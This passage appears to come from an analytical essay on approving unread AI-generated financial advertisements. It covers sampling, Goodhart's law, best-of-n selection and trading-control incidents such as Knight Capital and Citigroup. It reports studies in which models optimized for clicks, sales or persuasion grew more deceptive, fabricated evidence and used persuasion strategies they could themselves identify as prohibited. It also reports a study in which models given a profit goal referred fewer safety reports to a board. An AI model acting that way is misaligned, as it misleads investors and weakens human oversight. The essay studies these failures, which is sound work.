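*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the unaltered model and concentrates on partly written outputs that seem likely to end in failure.

Extrapolation has gone wrong before. When Jonas Salk developed his polio vaccine, he could measure the live virus only during the first two or three days of treatment with formaldehyde. The logarithm of the amount of live virus fell in a straight line, and extending that line to six days gave one infectious dose in 125 million cubic centimetres. Yet some lots still contained live virus after nine days. Cornfield and colleagues showed that this could happen if bits of tissue shielded a tiny fraction of the virus. The measurements would look the same for two and a half days,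 but the amount of live virus would then level off at one infectious dose in 50 cubic centimetres.

When a model is tested, the ten riskiest audience descriptions might all produce the same common fault, such as exaggerated returns. A forecast based on those ten may be accurate for exaggeration but miss a rarer fault with a different cause.

### A fault rate or an advertisement

Suppose the principal has drawn a random sample of 294 advertisements from a different batch, read it carefully and found nothing misleading. Have they approved advertisement number 7,214, which was not in the sample?

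There is a good argument that the principal hasn't approved advertisement 7,214. Their evidence about it is the same as their evidence about every other unread advertisement. They had the same reason to pass it whether or not it leaves out the fees. They have established that the batch probably contains fewer than 100 misleading advertisements, and decided that this is few enough. So they have approved a fault rate, and the release of a batch that is likely to meet it.

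If 99% likelihood is enough to accept a statement, a person can end up accepting statements that can't all be true, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. The person may therefore accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000. Together, these statements imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows to be false. This is a problem for the argument that variant 7,214 can be approved because it is at least 99% likely to be fine and people approve things on weaker evidence every day.

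A principal who approves every advertisement that is at least 99% likely to be fine will likewise approve all 10,000, even if they expect some to be misleading. Kyburg's solution was to deny that someone who accepts each of several statements must also accept all of them together. That may work for beliefs, but it helps the principal less, because their signature releases all the advertisements together.

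A person can judge every item individually and still expect some errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in their book but, having made mistakes in earlier books, also believes that at least one statement is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational by itself but the whole set is not.

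A principal who has read all 10,000 advertisements, and knows they usually miss some misleading ones, is in the same position as this author. They have considered each advertisement and have a reason for passing it, even though they expect some of their judgments to be wrong. A principal who has read 294 is more like somebody with a lottery ticket, because they know the odds for the other 9,706 but have no reason to pass any of them based on that advertisement itself.

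Defenders of sampling can reply that society authorizes many important things this way. Nobody tests every dose of vaccine or loads every bolt until it breaks, because the test would use up the product. They can argue that if sampling is good enough for a child's vaccine, it should also be enough for an advertisement.

The reply shows that it can be reasonable to release unexamined items, but not that anyone has judged each one. A health official who releases a batch of vaccine can defend the decision without claiming to know anything about a particular dose. The official also relies on more than a sample. In the 1950s the committee that approved polio vaccine gave as much weight to a factory's record of consistent production as to the tests on each batch. Reading an advertisement, unlike testing a dose of vaccine, doesn't destroy it. The firm samples advertisements to save time and money,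 so it has to show that the saving is worth the risk to investors.

### How much risk to accept

Statistics can't determine what fault rate is low enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner compares two claims, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison and that a batch of belt buckles is sound. People rightly demand more evidence for the first, because a mistake would be much worse. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey adds that the standard depends on what people will do with the product. The same test results might justify giving a vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. Similarly, a batch of advertisements might be acceptable for professional investors but not for people about to retire.

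Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends a stronger version of it. Whoever is right about science, somebody at the broker-dealer has to choose the 95% and the limit of 100. If an analyst chooses them and the principal signs the report without asking what they mean, the analyst has made the most important decision.

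The firm could start from the harm it is prepared to risk. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a campaign will do less than $10,000 of harm. If each misleading advertisement costs investors $100, the firm must rule out there being 100 or more, which means reading 294 advertisements and finding none misleading. At $1,000 each, the figure used earlier for the fund, it must rule out ten or more, which means finding none in 2,588. If a single advertisement could cost somebody $10,000 of their pension, it must rule out even one, which means finding none in 9,500.

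Manufacturers can choose a sample size by weighing the cost of testing against the cost of mistakes, but Cornfield and colleagues thought the harm from an infectious lot of vaccine could not be compared with either the cost of testing or the loss of good lots. For faults that serious, sampling saves very little time anyway, because reading a sample of 9,500 advertisements takes 317 hours and the principal could read the other 500 in 17 more.

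## Approving an objective

The principal could approve a goal instead of judging any text. They might sign the instruction "maximize clicks, be truthful." The model then writes the advertisements, and software shows people the ones that attract the most clicks.

### Ends and means

A defender of this arrangement could argue that people normally delegate this way. A manager who asks for a lower electricity bill doesn't expect to approve turning off each light. She wanted the result, so she has approved whatever produces it. By the same reasoning, the principal who approved getting clicks also approved advertisement 7,214, because it was a means of getting them.

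Immanuel Kant defended a version of this idea in 1785. He held that a rational person who wills an end also wills the means to it, but only the means that are indispensable and within their power. Someone who orders an omelette, for example, accepts that eggs must be broken. But the firm could have attracted clicks without leaving out the fund's fees. When an end can be reached in many ways, approving it doesn't show which of them the person would accept.

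A person can approve an objective without approving how it is achieved. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), Mr White uses a magic paw to wish for £200. His son then dies in an accident at work, and the employer pays the family £200 in compensation. Mr White got the money he wished for, but nobody would say he approved his son's death.

White named an exact sum in his wish but left out almost everything else he cared about. An employee told to raise £200 would understand, without being told, that nobody should die for it. Delegation between people works largely because they share such unstated limits. Language models have also learned many of these limits, from human writing and from later training, which is why 98% of the fund's advertisements are honest even though nobody read them. But the software that selects advertisements by their clicks has no such limits.

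In "The Monkey's Paw," Mr. White knows the paw is dangerous, so he may deserve blame for taking the risk. A principal who has seen what an earlier click-maximizing campaign produced and approves another may also deserve blame, but they still haven't judged the 7,214th advertisement the new campaign generates.

### What selection does to the batch

Suppose each of the 10,000 advertisements has an appeal score, which measures how strongly it attracts clicks. The scores of the 9,800 honest ones follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the 200 misleading ones have the same spread but a mean of 1, so a typical misleading advertisement is more appealing than about 84% of the honest ones. The higher mean is a plausible assumption because a promise of another 18% return is more attractive than a reminder that returns vary.

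For an advertisement with an appeal score of s, the odds that it is misleading are:

odds = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × e<sup>s − 0.5</sup>

At a score of 0, about one advertisement in 80 is misleading. At a score of 3 it is one in five, and at a score of 4 it is two in five. If the software keeps the 100 most appealing advertisements, about 17% of them will be misleading. Among the top ten it will be about 29%, and the most appealing one has a 40% chance of being misleading. Sorting by appeal is enough to cause this increase, even though the model produces misleading advertisements no more often than before.

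Selection also undermines the sampling method, because a random sample of what the model wrote provides little evidence about which advertisements people will see. A clean random sample of 294 supports the conclusion that less than 1% of the batch is misleading. But even if the true figure were only 1%, a one-point advantage for misleading advertisements would make them about 9% of the top 100 and 16% of the top ten. With a two-point advantage, they would make up 32% of the top 100. The principal can't tell from a clean sample how large the advantage is, because the sample contains no misleading advertisements whose appeal could be measured.

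### Goodhart's law and best-of-n

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes how optimizing a proxy can weaken its correlation with the purpose it stands for. For example, clicks may be a fair sign of a good advertisement, but they can become a less reliable one once someone starts choosing advertisements by their clicks.

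The simplest way to optimize a model's output is best-of-n selection, which means generating n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. It requires no further training. Researchers measure how far it shifts the distribution of outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula gives an upper bound on the shift, though not always its exact size:

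KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the bound. Because the bound depends only on n and not on what the score rewards, it can't show whether the shift is towards better advertisements or more misleading ones. A cruder but more useful limit here is the probability that at least one of the n drafts is misleading, since otherwise the winner can't be. If 2% of drafts are misleading, that probability is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>.

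| Drafts (n) | Upper bound on the KL shift | Chance that the winner is misleading, with a one-point advantage | Highest possible chance, whatever the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 7% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 15% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 40% | almost 100% |

A firm might well use best-of-n separately for each audience. If the model writes 100 drafts for each of 10,000 audiences and the software keeps the best draft for each, the campaign will contain about 1,500 misleading advertisements instead of 200.

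Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did the early work on measuring this effect. Because human judgments are expensive, they used one model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained other models to imitate its scores. They then selected outputs by the imitation's scores. As they selected harder, quality according to the original model rose at first and then fell, roughly following this curve for best-of-n:

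quality = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL shift, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and selecting any harder makes the results worse even though the imitation's scores keep rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in training methods that have no separate scoring model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave a formula relating the problem to the amount of preference data behind the score, and it fitted their experiments closely. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points to work on "catastrophic Goodhart", which can occur when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. Extreme overestimates are then fairly common, so the highest scores may mostly be mistakes.

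The closest match to "maximize clicks, be truthful" is a system that first removes outputs that break a rule and then picks the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies such systems. In its toy example, about one in 40 of the outputs that passed the filter were unsafe. These outputs were worse than the safe ones and had a lower average score, but their scores varied much more. The system chose an unsafe output 2.3% of the time with one draft and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 drafts. So misleading advertisements can win without being more appealing on average, as long as a few of them are extremely appealing.

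The effect was much smaller with real language models. On requests designed to provoke harmful answers, increasing n from 1 to 256 raised the share of unsafe selections from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different scoring model and the same drafts and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. Selection can therefore reduce bad outputs if the score happens to favour good ones. A firm that selects by clicks would have to find out whether its own score favours good or bad outputs.

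### Moloch's Bargain

Best-of-n can only choose from what a model already writes, but a firm can also train the model on the results of that selection. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, in simulated markets. In the sales task, each model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon. Twenty customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the pitches in each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on new products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

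| Model and training | Contests won against the original model | Misleading pitches, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but its tables show that these figures come from different versions of the training. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in deception, which is smaller than the variation between repeated checks. The 14.0% rise came from the other Llama model and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's rate rose by up to 57%, from about nine pitches to 15, although its sales barely increased. Deception increased in all four cases,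 but the sales results don't show that the models had to become more deceptive to sell more.

The other two tasks produced some larger effects. Models that wrote campaign statements for simulated voters gained 2.4 to 4.9 points, while disinformation rose by 22% to 27% and populist language by 6% to 13%. On simulated social media, Qwen gained up to 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the news article reported at least 78. Both models also encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. But Llama's social media disinformation fell by 15% to 29%, even though its posts became more popular.

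All the models had instructions to be truthful. The sales prompt, for example, asked for a pitch "staying true to the provided description". One trained model still advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. Deception increased despite the instructions, but El and Zou never ran the experiment without them, so they can't say how much worse the results would otherwise have been.

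In some respects, simulated customers are also easier to fool than real ones. They can't open the parcel and find that the case isn't silicone, or warn anyone else. Some played film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with simple demographic profiles, misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

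The researchers also tested one of the Llama models on real people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This matches the simulated result well, but it shows only that the pitches were more appealing. The researchers didn't test whether the people noticed misleading claims or would have punished the seller for them.

### Later experiments and real audiences

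Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, and rewarded them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Each model had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. Against a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

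Wei and colleagues also made the comparison missing from *Moloch's Bargain* by giving some models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable persuasion. Before training, this reduced the use of unacceptable strategies by 6% in one model and 14% in another, but the benefit faded as the models trained for persuasion. The models could identify the prohibited strategies in their written reasoning, but still used them in their arguments. This is good evidence that adding "be truthful" to an instruction is a weak safeguard if training rewards something else. The result calls for some caution because the same model played the juror and checked the arguments for deception.

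The best evidence from real audiences concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. In some conversations, the system generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a scoring model predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this best-of-n method increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect, since persuasive replies contained more factual claims, and telling a model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

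Advertisers have already used a model trained on clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-week test of Meta's AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers in 2024. The model rewrote advertisers' own text, and its click rate was 6.7% higher than that of an earlier model that only imitated good advertisements. The test shows that training on clicks works commercially, but the main results don't measure truthfulness, so they don't show whether the advertisements became more misleading. The advertisers also had to select each version before it ran, which a firm that approves only an objective would not do.

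An objective can affect a model's judgment even without selection or training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how eight models reviewed ambiguous safety reports at a fictional manufacturer. The models recommended telling the board in 74% of cases, but in only 61% when they were also instructed to maximize profitability. In a follow-up with four models, a goal of profit plus safety had nearly the same effect as profit alone, while a goal of safety alone had almost none. Three of the original eight models barely changed, so the choice of model matters. But if a principal approves "maximize sales, and refer doubtful cases to me", the first half of that instruction may lead the model to refer fewer cases.

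### Can an objective be made safe to approve?

A defender of approving objectives can accept all of this and reply that no sensible firm would tell a system only to maximize clicks. The firm could add constraints or penalties, limit how hard the system optimizes, or have someone review the winning advertisements. These measures differ in how they affect whether approval of the objective carries over to an individual advertisement.

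Limiting the system to outputs that the principal has already approved completely restores the transfer of approval from the objective to the outputs. For example, software could use clicks to choose among 50 opening sentences that the principal read and approved in advance, though the outputs would be somewhat less varied.

A constraint such as "be truthful" is different because somebody has to check it, and a violation can be as small as one word. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), human reviewers rejected an advertisement claiming that a sealant "Permanently Resists Discoloration" because the approved selling points included only "Resists Discoloration". Suppose an automatic check removes three quarters of the fund's 200 misleading advertisements. The remaining 50 are 0.5% of the batch, but if they keep their one-point advantage, four or five of them will be in the top 100. The share of misleading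 advertisements among those people see would then be more than twice what it was in the original batch.

A penalty subtracts points from any advertisement that appears misleading. In the fund example, a penalty of one point would cancel the misleading advertisements' advantage and bring their share of the top 100 back to 2%, while two points would reduce it to about 0.1%. But these figures assume that the system recognises every misleading advertisement. If it recognises three quarters of them, the other 50 compete without a penalty.

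Wei and colleagues reduced the models' use of unacceptable strategies by more than half by penalising it, but persuasion then improved by only about 27% during training, compared with about 75% or more when the researchers rewarded persuasion alone. Training the models first on honest examples from a stronger model gave better results on both measures. Distorted evidence, the more important problem for an investment advertisement, was harder to remove than pressure tactics. The same model imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the remaining deception may have become harder for it to detect. Models taught to recognise invented claims became almost perfect at it but still used unacceptable strategies about as often as before.

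People can also penalize only the faults they have thought of. Meta's engineers penalized AdLlama for length because its advertisements tended to be too long. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system that uses one model to steer headlines towards engagement and another to steer them away from clickbait. Either approach could still produce an advertisement that omits the fund's fees, since such an advertisement may be short and sober in tone.

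A firm can also limit how hard the system optimizes. Jiang and colleagues penalized AdLlama for moving too far from the model it started from, and a firm that uses best-of-n can choose a small n. If the firm allows only ten drafts, a clean sample becomes useful again. When at most 1% of drafts are misleading, the chance that the best of ten is misleading can't exceed about 10%, however appealing the misleading ones are. But the average winner would have an appeal score of about 1.5, compared with about 3.9 for the best of 10,000.

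Such a limit can stop selection from making things much worse, but it doesn't remove the misleading advertisements that were already there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise argues that reducing optimization during training doesn't repair an unreliable measure. Gentler selection also isn't always safer. Wachi and colleagues found that, with their better scoring model, a method designed to limit optimization chose unsafe outputs 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer form of selection on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit.

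Reviewing the advertisements after selection does the most to restore the transfer. If the software chooses 100 and the principal reads them all before any run, the principal has approved each one individually. This takes three hours and 20 minutes instead of 333 hours. It may be easier to do well, because people are better at finding things that are more common, and 17% of these advertisements are misleading instead of 2%. If the principal still misses 30% of the misleading ones, about five will get through. The principal must also read the replacements for any they refuse.

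The firm saves this time by showing people 100 advertisements instead of 10,000. If it wants the best of 100 drafts for each of 10,000 audiences, reading the 10,000 winners takes 333 hours again. The principal could read a sample of the winners instead. A sample of 294 would contain about 44 misleading advertisements, so the problem would be hard to miss. A clean sample would be evidence about the advertisements people were going to see, though it would still support only a conclusion about the fault rate.

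Review has to come after the last round of selection, which is difficult when a platform keeps selecting according to real clicks. The firm could let each advertisement run until 500 people have seen it, then pause it until the principal has read it. The principal would need to read only the advertisements that the firm wanted to show more widely, and no unread advertisement could reach more than 500 people. But if all 10,000 ran until they reached the limit, people would have seen the 200 misleading ones a total of 100,000 times before the principal read them.

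## Approving a system and its limits: automated trading

Stockbrokers have dealt with unread output for much longer than advertisers have. A trading program can send thousands of orders while a person is still reading the first one, so US and EU regulators don't generally require anyone to approve each order. They instead require people to approve the program and set limits on what it may send. Software checks every order against those limits, and staff monitor the results and can stop the program. A broker-dealer that already trades this way may wonder why it can't approve advertisements the same way.

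### What a limit can establish

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. Suppose a firm approves a trading program on the condition that a control blocks any order over $1 million. As long as the control works and no order can bypass it, the person who set the limit knows that no larger order will reach the market. They don't know which shares the program will buy or whether buying them is a good idea.

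Let C be the condition that the software checks, and P the property that the approver wants every output to have. If the software blocks everything that fails C, approval of the system establishes P for each released output only if:

every output that meets C also has P.

In trading, P is often something like "this can't cost the firm more than it can afford". An order's price and size largely determine whether that is true, so a numerical limit on each order can be very effective. The firm also needs a limit on the total, because a limit of $1 million per order would still allow 1,000 orders of $1 million each.

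Nobody has judged the individual order, even with both limits in place. The firm has given a de dicto approval, which allows any order within the limits to go to the market. This is usually good enough for trading because a bad order within tight limits does little damage. If the program buys $20,000 of the wrong stock, the firm can normally sell it at a small loss.

### The US market access rule

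The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar market, including those that let customers trade through their connection. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), which gives the text of the rule, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject:

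- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is outside set limits, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders for securities that the broker or customer is not allowed to trade

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", because a customer who wants to make a large trade quickly has a reason to loosen a limit. The one exception is that a broker may assign certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and has better information about the person behind the trade. The first broker must investigate that customer beforehand and remains responsible for the controls overall.

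The broker must review the controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the financial controls as the basis for this certificate. The certificate covers the controls, so the chief executive doesn't need to have seen any orders.

Since 2017, FINRA has also required the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a firm's stock-trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which involves passing an examination. The same applies to anyone who supervises that work day to day. A programmer's code determines which orders the firm sends, even if the programmer never places one.

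### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The EU has a more detailed set of requirements, known as RTS 6. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies several points at which a person must make a decision:

| When | What the firm must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from live markets and set limits on its orders and positions | Someone designated by senior management authorizes the launch |
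| Before a material change | Review the change, more thoroughly if it is larger | Someone designated by senior management reviews it |
| When the firm wants to send an order that a control has blocked | Treat it as a temporary exception for that trade | Risk managers verify it and a designated person authorizes it |
| When an algorithm reaches a preset number of repeated executions | Disable it automatically | A designated employee can switch it back on |
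| Every year | Assess the algorithms, the controls and the approval process | Senior management approves the report |

A person therefore approves an individual order mainly when a control has blocked it. This is a much better use of their time than approving every order, if blocked orders are rare enough for them to consider each one properly.

The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To cancel orders selectively, it must know which algorithm and which trader or customer is responsible for each one. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

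Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, though they don't have to be programmers. They must always be able to reach the people who can use the kill function. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the traders. These requirements closely match the conditions for meaningful approval, because they give someone the knowledge to recognize a problem and the power to act on it.

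### Changes, suppliers and AI

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, guidance for national regulators on supervising algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) notes in its announcement that the guidance is not binding. The briefing followed a review of pre-trade controls, which found that most firms had them but that their practices were "not always robust".

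Some firms have a trader authorize orders before they go out. ESMA holds that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply if a computer has determined an order's price, timing or quantity, because a person's authorization doesn't change how the order came about. The firm still needs the automatic limits, the testing and the kill function.

ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The same could happen to the fund's advertising model. If each of ten small edits to its instructions raised the share of misleading advertisements by 0.2 percentage points, the share would double from 2% to 4%, even though each edit might seem too minor to need a new review. The firm could avoid this by comparing the current system with the last version it tested, as well as with the previous day's version.

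RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA explains how the existing duties apply to it. Firms should consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a machine-learning component, and their annual assessment should cover their use of AI. They must be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, and they should allow for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. These financial rules are especially important because the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk.

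A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. According to ESMA, the contract should let the firm monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. A broker-dealer that applied this standard to advertising couldn't rely on a platform that changes advertisements after the firm has opted out. Some of Meta's customers said Meta did this to them.

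### Knight Capital's missing server

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a feature it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, the software that sent its orders to exchanges, could split a customer's order into smaller "child orders". An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares as they traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the router without testing Power Peg again. If anything switched Power Peg back on, it would keep sending child orders after the customer's order was filled.

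In July 2012 Knight updated the router so that its customers could take part in a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

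Seven servers then handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 per order. The trades involved 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Knight's staff tried to find the problem while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which caused more orders to activate Power Peg. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back.

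Several controls could have prevented this or reduced the damage:

- A second technician could have noticed that one server lacked the new code.
- A check that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have detected the endless repetition.
- An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have blocked further orders.
- A clear procedure for disconnecting the router could have stopped the trading sooner.

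Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but no software enforced it. Its main risk monitor showed positions after the trades and relied on someone to notice a problem. The monitor didn't display the limits, so that person also had to remember them. On a busy morning it ran late and gave inaccurate figures.

The annual certificate didn't help either. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012 without noticing the mistake in it: it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Correct wording wouldn't have made much difference, because the review behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff had mainly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked.

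Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Arguably, nobody approved the 4 million trades. The customers approved 212 orders, and Knight had decided to run a router with the new code, but the eighth server was running a different version. Approval of a system can cover what the system does only if the firm is running the version it approved.

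### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

At Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, by contrast, a person did approve the orders. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

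The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's banking supervisor, 65 of these were "hard" blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were "soft" warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A final confirmation window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

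The hard blocks had already stopped orders worth $248 billion. The system rejected another $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets, and sent the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day. Other controls suspended most of these orders after they had begun to trade. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, fourteen minutes after submitting it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount.

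An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup had a $2 billion limit on each of the 349 stocks, but together those limits would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million, which couldn't display the basket's value that day because of the missing data.

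Citigroup had also loosened a software control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

People were also supposed to monitor these orders. The team that normally did so was on leave and had handed the job to another desk eight minutes before the trader submitted the basket. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but didn't escalate them. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

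The trader had the authority and a button to cancel, and the final screen showed the correct total, but the order still went through both confirmations. This expensive error shows how repeated warnings can turn approval into a habit. Human oversight still helped, because the same trader later noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the remaining orders before either monitoring team reacted.

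ESMA's briefing recommends making soft warnings harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. It also states that a limit isn't a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order. When software splits an order automatically, firms should check the original order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. Checking the total would have helped at Knight, where each child order could look normal by itself.

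Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard limit of $4 billion on each basket. This would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it wouldn't stop a trader who typed an extra zero and created a $580 million basket instead of a $58 million one. A hard limit has to be at least as high as the largest legitimate trade, so it can still let through serious mistakes below that size.

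### When customers authorize trades in advance

Some investors let a broker choose trades without asking them each time. In these discretionary accounts, the customer approves a general arrangement, but a supervisor still has to consider the individual orders.

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, last amended in 2019, requires the customer to authorize one or more named people in writing and the firm to accept the account in writing. A designated person must then "approve promptly in writing each discretionary order entered" and review the account frequently for trades too large or too numerous for the customer's circumstances.

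The rule requires prompt approval of an "order entered", but not before the order goes to the market. This is closer to ratification than to approval in advance. The trade may already have happened by the time the supervisor reviews it, so they can't always refuse it. They can still try to correct a bad trade, compensate the customer or stop the broker from making more bad trades.

Reviewing the whole account can also reveal problems that no single order would. A broker who earns a commission on every trade might buy and sell sensible shares far too often. The supervisor could approve each order in good faith and notice the excessive trading only by looking at the orders together.

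The rule doesn't apply if the customer chooses the company and the number of shares and leaves only the time and price to the broker. For example, a customer might tell the broker to buy 100 shares of a particular company today at whatever time and price seem best. This permission normally expires at the end of the day unless the customer signs a different instruction.

The fund's advertising model is much less constrained than this broker because it generates its own wording. The principal who approves the model is also risking other people's money, unlike the customer, who is risking their own.

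### Why advertising is different

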